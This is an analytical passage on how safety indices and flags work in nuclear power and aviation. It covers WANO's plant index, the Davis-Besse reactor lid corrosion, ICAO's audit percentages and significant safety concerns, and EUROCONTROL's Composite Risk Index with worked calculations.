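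## The nuclear industry's weighted index and the Davis-Besse reactor

The operators' own organisations give reactors an overall score, though the NRC does not. US power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and operators worldwide founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. Both send experienced staff to review plants, and both combine performance indicators into a weighted index. Operators use the index to compare themselves with similar plants and to set targets.

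INPO and WANO do not publish their reviews of individual plants, and the comparison data they give operators are also confidential. Outsiders therefore depend on operators that publish their own scores, such as Ontario Power Generation (OPG), which runs the Darlington and Pickering plants in Canada. The table shows the ten indicators in the WANO index and the two plants' 2024 results from OPG's *2025 Benchmarking Report* (2025). Most of the results are averages over two or three years.

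| Indicator | Needed for full points | Darlington | Pickering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace accidents per 200,000 hours worked | 0.20 or less | 0 | 0 |
| Collective radiation dose (person-rem per reactor) | 80 or less | 52.66 | 65.77 |
| Fuel reliability (radioactive iodine in the coolant, microcuries per gram) | 0.0005 or less | 0.000161 | 0.000169 |
| Unplanned reactor trips per 7,000 hours | 0.5 or less | 0.310 | 0.382 |
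| Auxiliary feedwater: share of required time unavailable | 2% or less | 0 | 0 |
| Emergency AC power: share of required time unavailable | 2.5% or less | 0 | 0 |
| High-pressure injection: share of required time unavailable | 2% or less | 0.02% | 0 |
| Forced loss rate (output lost to unplanned shutdowns and power cuts) | 1% or less | 7.40% | 2.79% |
| Unit capability rate (output available outside planned outages) | 98% or more | 92.60% | 96.82% |
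| Water chemistry | 1.01 or less | 1.02 | 1.28 |
| **Overall score** | 100 | 74.74 | 84.95 |

OPG gives only some of the weights. It says the forced loss rate carries 15 points and the unit capability rate 10, and calls these the heaviest weights. Elsewhere it contradicts this by saying that reactor trips carry up to 15. It does not explain how a plant's points fall as its performance on an indicator worsens.

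### What a bad result costs

Darlington earned full points on all seven safety indicators (the first seven in the table) and missed the chemistry target by 0.01. It scored 74.74 because equipment failures had repeatedly forced one of its reactors to shut down after a major refurbishment. It lost 25.26 points, and the two production indicators are worth 25, so it probably got nothing for either.

That leaves 75 points for the other eight indicators. If they shared these equally, each would be worth about 9.4. A plant whose emergency generators were never available, but which earned full points on everything else, would then score 90.6. This is well above Darlington's score and above 83.66, the median for plants with the same type of reactor (the Canadian-designed CANDU). Nothing in the index's formula prevents such a high score, although a regulator would presumably stop the plant from running.

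The index limits compensation in one way. Once a plant reaches the full-points value on an indicator, doing better earns nothing more, so Darlington's low radiation dose can't make up for its shutdowns. The chemistry indicator applies the same principle to impurities in the water. Analysts divide the concentration of each impurity by its limit and average the ratios, but they count any ratio below 1 as 1. If four impurities were at half their limits and a fifth at double, a plain average would be 0.8, which looks better than having all five exactly at their limits, while the indicator would be 1.2. A single bad result still has less effect as the list grows. With ten impurities, one at double its limit and the rest within theirs, the indicator would be 1.1.

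Giving full points to every result past a certain value also hides differences between them. Pickering had three unplanned trips in 2024. One followed a fault in an electrical switchyard that cut off the reactor's normal AC power. Another happened because, during a shift change, staff missed a problem with removing heat from the reactor. Pickering still earned full points because its average was below 0.5 and the index counts trips regardless of severity. Its fuel reading was in the worst quarter of CANDU plants, but OPG reported it as "best quartile" because it was good enough for full points. The reading may be acceptable, but that label suggests it is among the best.

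The score also depends on which reactors it includes. OPG's scorecard for 2025, which mostly covers single years, puts Darlington's 2024 fuel reading at 0.0029, nearly six times the limit for full points. The benchmarking report gives 0.000161 for the same year, probably because it uses only one reactor's latest operating quarter. Darlington's other reactors were still in refurbishment or had returned to service too recently to be included in the three-year average.

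### How the scores have moved

Pickering's score rose from 73.8 in 2021 to 88.1 in 2025. Darlington's reached 91.4 in 2022 and fell to 71.1 in 2025, against a target of 80.2. Its score dropped in 2025 even though its forced loss rate improved that year from 12.07% to 2.01%. Averaging over three years prevents a plant's score from rising too quickly after a bad year, but the score can also fall while the plant is recovering.

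WANO changed the formula in 2024. The index now counts manual as well as automatic shutdowns, and accidents to contractors as well as employees. WANO also replaced a production measure that penalised planned outages with one that doesn't. Pickering moved from the third quartile to the second that year, even though its results on chemistry, forced losses and capability had got worse. OPG attributes the move mainly to the new definitions and weights.

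The Nuclear Energy Institute's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020) reports steady improvement. It quotes INPO's chief executive, who told a Senate committee in 2019 that all 12 areas in the WANO index had improved since 1990. By INPO's own index, plants at the lower quartile were doing better than the median plant had in 2006. Unplanned reactor trips fell from 285 in 1988 to fewer than 50 a year.

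The institute also claims that every INPO and NRC indicator improved over the previous 20 years, but its own chart of INPO's safety-system indicator doesn't show this. The share of reactors meeting INPO's goals for keeping three standby safety systems available was 98% in 2004 and 97% in 2018, with a low of 93% in between. Although 98% left little room for improvement, the index rose because of other components, and these three systems are among the most important in an accident.

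The institute defends putting electricity production in the same index as safety by arguing that a well-run plant is both safe and productive, since reliable equipment causes fewer shutdowns and is more likely to work in an emergency. It tested this with the NRC's risk models for six types of reactor, comparing recent data on equipment failures and plant upsets with data from before the industry's risk-based reforms. The estimated core damage frequency was 2.7 to 6.8 times lower with the recent data, which is good evidence that reliability and safety tend to improve together. But as the institute acknowledges, the models assume that a plant complies fully with its licence and the regulations. They would not count the risk from an unnoticed violation.

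### The hole in the reactor lid

Davis-Besse, in Ohio, had such a violation. Its cooling water contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction but can corrode ordinary steel if it leaks and becomes concentrated. Water had been leaking through cracks in a nozzle, one of the tubes that carry the control rods through the lid of the reactor vessel. On 5 March 2002, workers repairing the cracks found by chance that the acid had eaten through the lid's 6.63 inches (17 cm) of carbon steel. According to *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, the cavity had a surface area of roughly 20 to 30 square inches. The pressure was held only by a thin stainless-steel lining that was not meant for that purpose. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water through the hole and depended on its emergency systems to prevent a meltdown.

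The override worked quickly once people knew about the cavity, but by then the corrosion had gone on for years. On 13 March, eight days after the discovery, the agency issued a letter requiring its approval before the plant could restart, as NRC (2002) later reminded the company.

Senior managers at the NRC had rated Davis-Besse average, and the indicators the agency began using in 2000 did not reveal the corrosion either. The coolant leakage indicator compares a plant's leakage with its licensed limit, and this leak was far below that limit. INPO does not publish its plant reviews, so outsiders cannot readily check whether its reviewers did any better.

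Warning signs appeared outside the indicators. Boric acid had spread through the containment building, clogging filters on radiation monitors and coating air coolers, so staff had to replace or clean them unusually often. During a refuelling outage in 2000, the NRC's resident inspector was shown evidence of rust and boric acid on the lid. Operators of similar plants had found cracked nozzles. In late 2001 NRC staff prepared an order that would have shut Davis-Besse for inspection by 31 December. The company objected, and the agency let the plant run until 16 February.

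In 1993 the industry concluded that severe corrosion of a reactor lid was unlikely, because plants would detect a leaking nozzle before much damage occurred. The NRC agreed, according to its brochure *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*.

An override can act only on a breach that an indicator or inspection detects. Even the strictest worst-of rule would have left Davis-Besse's rating unchanged, because nobody had recorded the condition of the lid as a breach. More inspections help, but they help less if the inspectors share a mistaken belief. If each inspection had an independent 50% chance of catching the leak, three inspections would all miss it only one time in eight. But staff at Davis-Besse had long attributed the boric acid to leaking joints above the lid, so they could mistake a new deposit for more of the same leakage, and another inspection would add little.

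The production indicators would not have helped either. A reactor has to be stopped for an inspection of its lid, so postponing the inspection keeps output high in the short term. Davis-Besse eventually lost two years of production, so the institute's link between safety and reliability held in the long run, but production fell only after the discovery, too late to serve as a warning.

### What the NRC changed

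An NRC task force spent the summer of 2002 investigating how the agency had missed the problem. Its working notes, *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force Meeting* (2002), list as a root cause the failure of the NRC and the industry to assess earlier experience of cracked nozzles and boric acid corrosion. The final report in September also concluded that the plant had not given safety problems enough attention, and that the NRC had failed to bring together information it already had when assessing the plant. According to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*, the task force made 51 recommendations and senior managers endorsed all but two.

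One remedy was to compare the agency's conclusions with those of outsiders. At each plant's annual review, NRC staff now consider independent assessments, such as those by INPO and visiting teams from the International Atomic Energy Agency, to check the NRC's own process. They used to do this at a formal mid-year meeting too, but the commissioners approved ending those meetings in 2016.

Comparing the two assessments is useful when they can fail for different reasons. If each misses a serious problem 20% of the time and the misses are independent, both will miss it only 4% of the time. If both rely on the same assumption, as the industry and the NRC did in 1993, the second assessment may add almost nothing. The public can't tell how often the two disagree because INPO's assessments are confidential.

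The agency also paid more attention to the cross-cutting themes described earlier, which include whether staff feel free to raise safety concerns. It reports recurring weaknesses in these themes in a plant's annual assessment letter, but they do not affect the plant's column, so in effect they are a separate flag. The agency discusses staff's freedom to raise concerns there only if it has already taken up the subject with the operator in a meeting or formal correspondence.

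The 2014 staff review found that these formal cross-cutting issues did not precede declining performance, possibly because they contain little information about the future. They are based on counts of inspection findings, so they omit any problem the inspectors missed, such as the hole at Davis-Besse before anyone had recorded it.

But the result could also mean that the flags worked. If an operator responds to a cross-cutting issue by fixing the underlying weakness, the expected decline doesn't happen, and the flag looks like a poor predictor. To separate the two explanations, the NRC would need to compare plants that had similar weaknesses, with and without flags. Without that comparison, the review is a good reason not to move plants between columns because of these flags, but a weaker reason to stop collecting them.

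### WANO's continuous monitoring

WANO has since tried to shorten the time between a plant's decline and someone noticing it. Its teams still visit each reactor every four years, but it now also collects key data every quarter (Dalton, 2026, *WANO Increases Ability To Monitor Nuclear Plant Performance And Predict Trends*). By the end of 2025 the new system covered more than 400 reactors. It uses around 60 indicators, including some leading ones, such as whether maintenance backlogs are growing. OPG also tracks its maintenance backlogs, but they are not part of the ten-indicator index.

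AI tools, some of which WANO helped develop, analyse 35 years of peer reviews and predict how a plant's performance will change. WANO uses the results to decide which reactors need help first, and operators that see a decline can ask for support. But Naoki Chigusa, WANO's chief executive, did not describe any result that would automatically shut down a plant.

Sixty indicators are more likely than ten to include the one that matters, and quarterly data could reveal a growing backlog years before the next visit. But checking more indicators more often also creates more chances for false alarms. If each indicator had a 1% chance of a false alarm every quarter, independently of the others, about 45% of healthy reactors would have at least one. Across 400 healthy reactors, that would be roughly 180 a quarter, too many for WANO to send a team to each. Looking for patterns across several indicators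 should reduce the number, although Chigusa gave no figures on how often the predictions have been right.

Because the model is trained on peer reviews, its predictions also depend on which problems reviewers noticed and wrote down, and more frequent data won't change that. It might have picked up the repeated filter changes at Davis-Besse if someone had reported them as an indicator, but it had no way to measure the lid, because that required someone to clean off the boric acid and look at the steel.

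## ICAO's country audits: percentage scores and significant safety concerns

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets safety standards for international flights, audits governments rather than airlines. Its auditors check how well each member state supervises its airlines, airports, pilots and air traffic controllers, and ICAO publishes the result as a percentage. If a state lets someone operate without meeting minimum requirements, and this creates an immediate danger to international flights, ICAO can also raise a "significant safety concern", which it reports as a separate flag beside the percentage.

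ICAO began these audits in 1999. Since 2013 it has supplemented them with smaller checks and with information that states report online. By January 2025 ICAO had audited or otherwise checked 187 of its 193 member states, and those 187 oversee 99% of international air traffic.

### How an audit becomes a percentage

Auditors work through a list of "protocol questions". The edition they used from 2022 to 2024 had 790. Each question belongs to one of eight audit areas: legislation, the organisation of the aviation authority, personnel licensing, aircraft operations, airworthiness, accident investigation, air navigation services and aerodromes. Each also belongs to one of eight "critical elements", which ICAO regards as the building blocks of an oversight system. Elements 1 to 5 cover what a state sets up, such as laws and a trained inspectorate, and elements 6 to 8 cover how it uses them. The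 table shows the average percentages for 159 states, from ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*.

| Critical element | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Aviation law | 73.9 | 78.3 |
| 2. Detailed regulations | 65.8 | 74.9 |
| 3. Aviation authorities and their functions | 60.8 | 72.6 |
| 4. Qualified technical staff | 48.5 | 63.2 |
| 5. Guidance, tools and safety information | 63.8 | 71.7 |
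| 6. Licensing and certification | 69.4 | 74.0 |
| 7. Surveillance of licence holders | 58.6 | 63.1 |
| 8. Resolution of safety issues | 55.1 | 57.1 |
| **All questions** | 62.47 | 68.67 |

Before a visit, the state assesses itself against the questions and uploads its evidence. The auditors then mark each question satisfactory, not satisfactory or not applicable. They visit airlines and airports only to see whether the regulator has done its job there. According to ICAO's *ANS USOAP Update* (2020), a reviewer at headquarters who was not on the team then re-evaluates each answer. The state has 45 days to comment on the draft report and must prepare a plan to correct each failure.

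The percentage is called Effective Implementation, and the formula is:

Effective Implementation (%) = satisfactory questions / applicable questions × 100

Every applicable question has the same weight. If all 790 apply, each failed question lowers the score by 0.13 points, so a state has to fail 79 to lose ten points. A state that does not design or build aircraft can skip the questions on those subjects, which makes each remaining question count slightly more. If this and other exemptions left it with 600 questions, each would be worth 0.17 points.

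An audit area has 99 questions on average. A state that failed every question in an area of that size, such as aircraft operations, and passed all the others would score about 87.5%. That is far above the world average, even though the state would not be supervising its airlines properly.

ICAO applies something close to a worst-of rule within each question, then averages the results of several hundred questions. Most questions about certification are satisfactory only if the state has completed the process for every organisation that needs a certificate. A state that has certified 19 of its 20 international airports therefore fails the question, just as it would if it had certified none, although one failed question hardly affects its score. To turn a failed answer into a satisfactory one, the state must resolve every deficiency listed in the finding, and ICAO must verify the evidence.

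### What the average hides

The table shows that between 2014 and 2024, scores for the five elements that cover laws, staff and procedures rose by 9.6 points on average, while scores for the three that cover actual licensing, surveillance and correction rose by only 3.7. The contrast is greatest in ICAO's Western and Central African region, where states averaged 82.6% for aviation law in 2024 but 35.7% for resolving safety issues. Passing a law is probably easier than paying inspectors every year to enforce it. The overall score conceals this difference because it gives the same credit for a satisfactory answer on either kind of element.

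An expert group appointed to review the programme had already criticised the score on these grounds. ICAO's *Recommendations Made by the Group of Experts* warns that "even significant gaps" in a state's oversight may be "averaged out". The experts also thought that many of the roughly 1,000 questions then in use did not belong in the score. Some had nothing to do with safety oversight, including questions about help for victims' families, pandemics and the environmental certification of aircraft. Others tested recommended practices, so a state could lose points for not following practices that were optional.

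Irrelevant questions can raise some states' scores and lower others'. Suppose two states each pass 500 of 1,000 questions, and 100 of the questions are irrelevant. The first state passes 90 of those and the second passes 10. Both score 50%, but without the irrelevant questions the first would score 45.6% and the second 54.4%. The experts predicted that removing such questions would move some states up and others down.

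The number of questions on a subject also determines its weight, whether or not anyone intended this. The experts counted 13 questions on granting exemptions from the rules, eight on handling amendments to ICAO's standards, and eight on notifying ICAO where national rules differ from them. Together these 29 questions were worth nearly three points. Some of them repeated a question already asked in another area. Air navigation had up to seven questions on implementing the same requirement, one for each branch of the service, while other areas had one.

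The group recommended cutting the list by 10–20%, removing duplicates and keeping a balance between areas. The reduction from about 1,000 questions to 790 roughly matches that recommendation. It makes the score more relevant but barely more sensitive, since each question's share rose only from 0.10 to 0.13 points.

The experts also proposed reporting two more percentages. ICAO now calculates an implementation score from elements 6 to 8 alone, and a priority score from the questions most closely tied to operational risk. The experts suggested that 20–25% of the list should have priority. If there were 160 priority questions, failing ten of them would lower the overall score by 1.3 points and the priority score by 6.3. This is an improvement for officials who look at both scores, and ICAO tells states with low priority scores to correct the problems urgently. But the priority score is still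 an average. One failure would lower it by 0.6 points, and a missing procedure and an unsupervised airline would count equally if priority questions covered both.

The experts kept the overall score, partly because states were familiar with it. They also wanted ICAO to show it next to a measure of each state's exposure to risk, such as traffic volume. A score of 65% may be tolerable in a country with one small airline but worrying in a country with forty airlines.

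### Scores that can only rise between audits

ICAO aims to audit every state at least once every six years, although it sometimes lacks the resources. Between audits it sends validation missions, which re-examine only the questions a state previously failed. A validation mission can therefore raise the state's score but not lower it, and ICAO acknowledges in its 2020 guidance that this may give a false impression.

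For example, a state might pass 474 of 790 questions in a full audit and score 60%. Four years later, a validation mission confirms that it has corrected 79 of its failures, raising its score to 70%. If half the inspectors have left in the meantime and another 79 answers would no longer be satisfactory, the true score is still 60%. In effect, ICAO carries forward passes as well as failures, without checking whether the passes are still deserved.

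Full audits often lower a state's score. From 2013 to 2017, 27 of ICAO's 46 audits lowered the score and 17 raised it. Repeat audits between 2014 and 2024 had better results: the score rose in 50 cases, by 20.8 points on average, and fell in 39, by 15.3 points. ICAO concludes that its audits have a positive effect, and the net gain of 4.9 points supports this to some extent. However, ICAO chooses states for audit partly by risk, so the results may not be typical. A fall of 15 points also means that about 120 answers had become unsatisfactory by the time of the new audit, so in some countries the public score had presumably been too high for years.

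States can also delay an audit. They had ten activities postponed between 2022 and 2024, according to ICAO (2025), a progress report to member states. The same report gives a world average of 67.71% at the end of 2024, almost one percentage point below the figure in the table. For a single state, that difference would be about eight questions.

It is also unclear how much safer a higher score makes flying. ICAO compares the number of fatal accidents since 1999 with the number that would have occurred if the lowest accident rate of 1975–1999 had continued as traffic grew. The actual number is lower, but ICAO credits better technology and other safety measures as well as the audits. Comparing countries with similar traffic whose scores moved in different directions would be a better test of the audits.

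### How ICAO raises and removes a concern

A significant safety concern requires that a state has allowed the holder of an approval to use it without meeting the minimum requirements, and that there is an immediate risk to international aviation. A state might meet both conditions if it lets an airline carry passengers abroad without having checked the airline's maintenance. A state with no procedure for updating its regulations fails an audit question, but that failure is not a significant safety concern.

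ICAO marks some questions as particularly likely to reveal a concern. In air navigation services, it rates the sensitivity of six questions as high, 19 as medium and 18 as low. If a country fails one of these, that is a reason to investigate further, but someone still has to judge whether the risk is immediate.

A concern can come from an audit, a validation mission or a mandatory request for information. Ignoring such a request, missing its deadline or sending an incomplete answer can also lead to a finding or a concern. A team leader who notices a possible problem during a visit immediately tells ICAO headquarters and the state's coordinator. The concern is still preliminary, but the state is expected to correct the problem or reduce the risk at once if it can. The auditors describe the concern to officials at the closing briefing, and the team leader sends the evidence to headquarters,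 where a validation committee decides whether to confirm the concern.

The third edition of ICAO's *Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Manual*, which ICAO has since replaced, describes what happens next. ICAO asks the state to take immediate action and sets a deadline for evidence that it has done so. If the state misses the deadline, ICAO notifies all member states through a restricted website. It also informs the public, and its online viewer of audit scores carries a note explaining what a concern means. The concern stays open until the state has dealt with every deficiency listed in the finding and ICAO has confirmed this from documents or a visit.

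The committee's review protects states against false alarms, which matter more for significant safety concerns than for the percentage score. A state loses 0.13 points if an auditor wrongly fails it on one question, but if ICAO wrongly confirms a concern, other countries may turn the state's airlines away. The drawback is that an airline may keep flying while ICAO and the state exchange evidence.

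ICAO identified eleven significant safety concerns from 2022 to 2024. Five concerns were resolved in that period, but only three of those were new. Nine were open at the end of 2024, in Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe. Eight of the nine dated from those three years. The other had been open since 2018, a very long time for a problem that ICAO considers an immediate risk. It is probably Bhutan's, because a validation mission there in 2018 found a concern about air traffic services and the information supplied to pilots. ICAO cannot close an airport or ground an airline, and according to the manual it fully respects each state's authority over safety.

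A state can also avoid a concern without improving its oversight. The expert group found that some states, when told of a possible concern, revoked the approvals of the operators involved. This is the right first step because it removes the immediate danger, and ICAO then does not raise the concern. But the regulator that approved an unqualified operator still has the same staff and procedures and could approve another. The experts therefore advised ICAO to watch such states more closely and help them strengthen their regulators.

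Cases like this may be common. ICAO's separate security audit programme has its own version of the flag. From 2022 to 2024 it identified ten significant security concerns, and states dealt with another 17 preliminary ones before ICAO posted them. The number of posted concerns is a poor guide to how often auditors find something dangerous.

### What a concern tells a passenger

ICAO's public viewer, *Safety Audit Results*, says that a significant safety concern means the state is not supervising its airlines, airports and air traffic services well enough, and does not necessarily indicate a deficiency in any of them. This is hard to reconcile with the definition of a concern, which requires that someone is operating below the minimum requirements and creating an immediate risk.

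Both statements can be true if the requirement the operator has not met is a proper check by the regulator. An airline that has not had this check may be well run, and may have passed inspections by foreign authorities or its own industry, or it may be dangerous. ICAO's auditors cannot tell which, because they do not audit airlines.

The distinction is reasonable, but it makes the flag hard for the public to use, because a passenger can't tell from it which of two airlines from the same country is safer. ICAO's *Evolution of the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP) Continuous Monitoring Approach* (2025) includes a draft resolution for member states to adopt, under which ICAO would continue to publish concerns so that people can "make an informed decision about the safety of air transportation". But in its answers to frequently asked questions, ICAO refers anyone asking about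 a particular airline to the travel advice of national or regional authorities.

Officials get more. The profile that ICAO gives member states shows the overall, priority and implementation scores together with any open concern.

### Thailand in 2015

ICAO audited Thailand in January 2015 and found serious weaknesses in how its Department of Civil Aviation supervised airlines. Payload Asia's *ICAO officially issues an SSC against Thailand* reported that the country had met only 21 of 100 criteria, with problems in areas including personnel licensing and training. That number should not be read as Thailand's Effective Implementation score, since a full audit at the time had roughly ten times as many questions. The department did not adequately correct the problems, and ICAO published a significant safety concern in June.

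Other governments restricted airlines in response to ICAO's concern, in some cases before ICAO had made it public. In the spring of 2015, Japan and South Korea refused to let Thai airlines add flights, including charters, although existing scheduled services continued. The restriction applied to every Thai airline because the doubt was about the authority that had certified them all.

Thailand replaced the department with a new Civil Aviation Authority in October 2015 and began recertifying its international airlines from scratch. Airlines that had not passed by September 2017 had to stop flying abroad, and ICAO removed the concern the following month. Thailand's response differed from the revocations that worried the expert group because it also rebuilt the regulator. The process took more than two years, which suggests why a state under pressure might prefer to just withdraw a few approvals.

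Thailand's incentive to act came from the flag and the foreign restrictions that followed. If the concern had rested on ten failed questions out of 1,000, correcting them would have raised its score by one percentage point, and so small a change would not have prompted the same action.

### Verdicts without a score

The United States and the European Union both make their own decisions about foreign aviation, and neither publishes a percentage. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) puts a country in Category 1 if its regulator meets ICAO's standards for licensing, operating and maintaining aircraft, and in Category 2 if it does not. Airlines from a Category 2 country can continue their existing services to the United States under closer inspection, but cannot expand them or start new ones. US airlines cannot sell seats on those airlines' flights under their own flight numbers.

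The FAA put Thailand in Category 2 in December 2015. No Thai airline was flying to the United States at the time, so the downgrade mainly prevented one from starting. Thailand did not return to Category 1 until April 2025, more than seven years after ICAO removed its concern. ICAO required Thailand to correct the specific deficiencies behind the concern, while the FAA required it to meet the standards in all the subjects the FAA examines.

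The EU Air Safety List can name a single airline or every airline certified in a country. Most listed airlines are banned from flying in the EU, while some may fly there only with particular aircraft. The European Commission decides which airlines to list with advice from national experts, who consider evidence about the airline as well as its regulator. In December 2015, the same month as the FAA's decision, the EU chose not to ban any Thai airline. Thailand was therefore under an ICAO concern, in the lower US category and absent from the EU list at the same time, and the three decisions could all have been correct.

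Under a two-category verdict, good results can't offset bad ones, but partial progress is hidden, as it is under the "one out, all out" rule for rivers. A country that narrowly misses the US standard and one with hardly any inspectors are both in Category 2, though their ICAO percentages would differ. The US verdict also penalises good airlines for their government's failings. The EU can avoid this by listing airlines individually, but only if it has reliable evidence about each one.

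Some of that evidence comes from inspections of foreign aircraft when they land. ICAO has identified US and European inspection results, along with data from an industry audit programme, as possible indicators for deciding which states to audit first. Information used this way cannot change a state's percentage. If inspectors abroad kept finding worn tyres or missing equipment on a country's aircraft, ICAO could send auditors sooner, but the published score would stay the same until the audit.

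## European air traffic: a composite risk index, alert levels and minimum levels

ICAO may go six years between audits of a country, but air traffic control produces safety data every day. Controllers, pilots and engineers report aircraft that came too close together, vehicles that strayed onto runways and equipment that failed. EUROCONTROL, an intergovernmental organisation that supports air traffic management across Europe, has combined these reports into a weighted index. ICAO's guidance is to compare an organisation's latest figures with its past ones. The European Union sets its safety targets for safety management rather than incidents, and each air traffic control provider must reach a minimum level in every area of safety management.

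### The Composite Risk Index

*Composite risk index* (Pejovic, 2020) describes the first version of EUROCONTROL's index. That version covers accidents, technical failures and several kinds of operational incident, including runway incursions, unauthorised entries into airspace and separation infringements, in which aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. Countries grade each incident A (serious), B (major), C (significant), D (severity not determined) or E (no safety effect). The table shows the main weights.

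| Incident | Serious (A) | Major (B) | Significant (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation infringement | 0.11196 | 0.09100 | 0.01068 |
| Runway incursion | 0.06798 | 0.02428 | 0.00486 |
| Unauthorised entry into airspace | 0.03046 | 0.02453 | 0.00328 |
| Technical failure | 0.02597 | 0.00651 | 0.00281 |

An accident has a weight of 0.54646, so it counts as much as about five serious separation infringements or 51 significant ones.

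EUROCONTROL's experts agreed on a permitted range for each weight by brainstorming and voting. An optimisation then searched those ranges for the combination that made countries' scores vary least from year to year between 2015 and 2018. This was meant to keep sudden changes in reporting from disturbing the index. However, weights chosen for stability will also tend to make the index less sensitive to real changes in safety.

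The experts' limits strongly affected the weights. The limits allowed separation infringements between 40% and 55% of the total weight for operational incidents, and the optimisation gave them 55%. It gave runway incursions, airspace entries and other operational incidents the lowest share allowed, so a major separation infringement counts for more than a serious runway incursion. Pejovic says the weights represent human perception of risk, but probably few controllers would rank those two events that way.

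EUROCONTROL also counts incidents without a severity grade, spreading them across the other grades in proportion to the country's recent record. If a country has 20 ungraded separation infringements, and 10% of its past ones were major, the calculation adds two major infringements. This assumes that ungraded incidents resemble the rest, which may be wrong if investigators take longest to grade the serious ones.

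The formula is:

CRI = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … + nₖwₖ) / N

Here n is the estimated number of occurrences of each type and severity, w is the weight, and N is the total number of occurrences in the year. To compare countries with different amounts of traffic, EUROCONTROL then divides the result by the country's flight hours.

### A worked calculation

A hypothetical country reports 200 occurrences in a year.

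| Occurrence | Number | Weight | Number × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious runway incursion | 1 | 0.06798 | 0.06798 |
| Major separation infringement | 4 | 0.09100 | 0.36400 |
| Significant separation infringement | 30 | 0.01068 | 0.32040 |
| Significant runway incursion | 15 | 0.00486 | 0.07290 |
| No safety effect | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **200** | | **0.82528** |

Its index is 0.82528 / 200, or 0.0041. If it also had an accident, the weighted total would be 1.37174 and the index would rise by 65%, to 0.0068.

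If staff had also reported another 200 events with no safety effect in the year of the accident, the index would be 1.37174 / 401, or 0.0034, which is 17% lower than before the accident. The formula calculates an average per report, so harmless events dilute serious ones. The index has no cap or separate flag to prevent this.

Dividing the average per report by flight hours adds another distortion. If a second country has twice the flight hours and twice as many occurrences of every kind, its average is the same as the first country's, so the division makes its score half as high even though their incident rates are the same. Dividing the weighted total by flight hours alone would give the two countries the same score.

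Pejovic calculated the index for 39 countries in 2018. Three had unusually high normalised scores, above 0.5. Ten scored above 0.18, the upper quartile, which a quarter of the countries exceed by definition.

She presents the index as a quick overview that senior managers can use to follow trends and compare countries. She warns against treating it as "an absolute measuring stick" because the probabilities are uncertain, the severity grades are partly subjective, and the result depends on the quality of the data.

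### Two versions, two trends

EUROCONTROL's *Composite Risk Index Methodology* (2020) describes a revised index that takes more account of local conditions. It keeps the original calculation as one component and adds others for traffic, airspace complexity and reporting practices. Experts judged how important each component was, and the final index is the weighted sum of the components.

Within the new components, most weights come from principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the combinations of variables accounting for most of the differences between countries. In the part for traffic and complexity, flight hours have a weight of 24% and the complexity score 23%. These weights depend on how the variables vary together, so a variable can have a large weight without having much effect on the risk of a collision.

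Under the first version, the normalised index for the whole EUROCONTROL area fell in 2017 and again in 2018. Under the revised version, it rose in 2018 to roughly its 2016 level, and EUROCONTROL does not explain the rise. A manager who saw only the overall figure would draw opposite conclusions about 2018 depending on the version.

EUROCONTROL compares the index to a thermometer, whose readings should prompt people to look for causes. Countries can examine each component separately, and EUROCONTROL has offered them confidential comparisons with unnamed neighbours. In its annual review of safety priorities, EUROCONTROL (2025) analysed only serious and major incidents from a 2024 sample, so harmless reports could not dilute the results.

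### Weights from pairwise comparisons

An earlier index, the Aerospace Performance Factor, took its weights from experts. Smurthwaite, Lintner and Smith describe how the FAA used it to plot the performance of US airspace over time, and report that easyJet, the Irish Aviation Authority, Britain's air traffic control provider and EUROCONTROL also adopted it. Experts compare two kinds of event at a time and judge which matters more. If they consider event A twice as important as B, and B three times as important as C, the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Each weight is easier to defend than one chosen for stability because it reflects a judgement of how much the events matter. But the index still adds up past incidents, so a fall in minor ones can hide a rise in serious ones. Kovacova, Licu and Lintner (2018), in *Aerospace performance factor and its potential advances*, also question how well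 records of past failures can predict the next incident. They are criticising traditional safety measurement, but the criticism applies to any index built from the same records.

Spain's air traffic control provider, ENAIRE, still publishes a weighted index and sets a ceiling for it. The *2025-2027 Service Charter* gives a result of 11.64 for 2025, when the ceiling was 13.30. The ceiling falls to 12.15 in 2026 and 11 in 2027. The index fell by 22% from 2024 even though traffic rose, so the 2024 figure must have been about 14.9. The falling ceiling requires steady improvement, but a provider could stay below it after a serious incident if it had few other incidents.

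### Alert levels from an organisation's own past

Alert levels need no weights because each applies to a single indicator. ICAO's *Alert levels calculation* takes the indicator's average and standard deviation over the preceding period and draws lines one, two and three standard deviations above the average. In ICAO's example, an organisation's rates over four years were 3.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 2.5. The average is 3 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the lines are at 3.5, 4 and 4.5.

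Under ICAO's guidance, an alert occurs if one reading is above the highest line, two successive readings are above the middle line, or three successive readings are above the lowest. The table shows how often each rule gives a false alarm when nothing has changed, assuming independent, normally distributed readings.

| Rule | Calculation | Chance for a given reading or run | Chance in a year of monthly readings |
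|---|---|---|---|
| One reading above 3 SD | 0.00135 | 0.13% (1 in 741) | 1.6% |
| Two successive readings above 2 SD | 0.02275² | 0.05% (1 in 1,932) | 0.6% |
| Three successive readings above 1 SD | 0.15866³ | 0.40% (1 in 250) | 3.4% |

The chance that at least one rule gives a false alarm during the year is about 5%. It rises to about 66% for an organisation with 20 independent indicators, according to the false-alarm formula.

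The third rule causes most of the false alarms, but it is also the best at detecting a modest deterioration. If the true rate rises by one standard deviation, the chance that three successive readings are all above the lowest line is 12.5%, compared with 2.3% for a single reading above the highest line.

These figures assume that the organisation knows its true average and standard deviation. If it estimates them from four readings, as in ICAO's example, the chance that the next reading is above the highest line is about 5%, nearly forty times the figure in the table. With twelve readings it is still about 0.9%. Counts of rare events also do not follow a normal distribution. If an organisation averages one incident a month and the incidents are independent, the highest line is at four. The chance of five or more in a month is 0.37%, almost three times the figure in the table.

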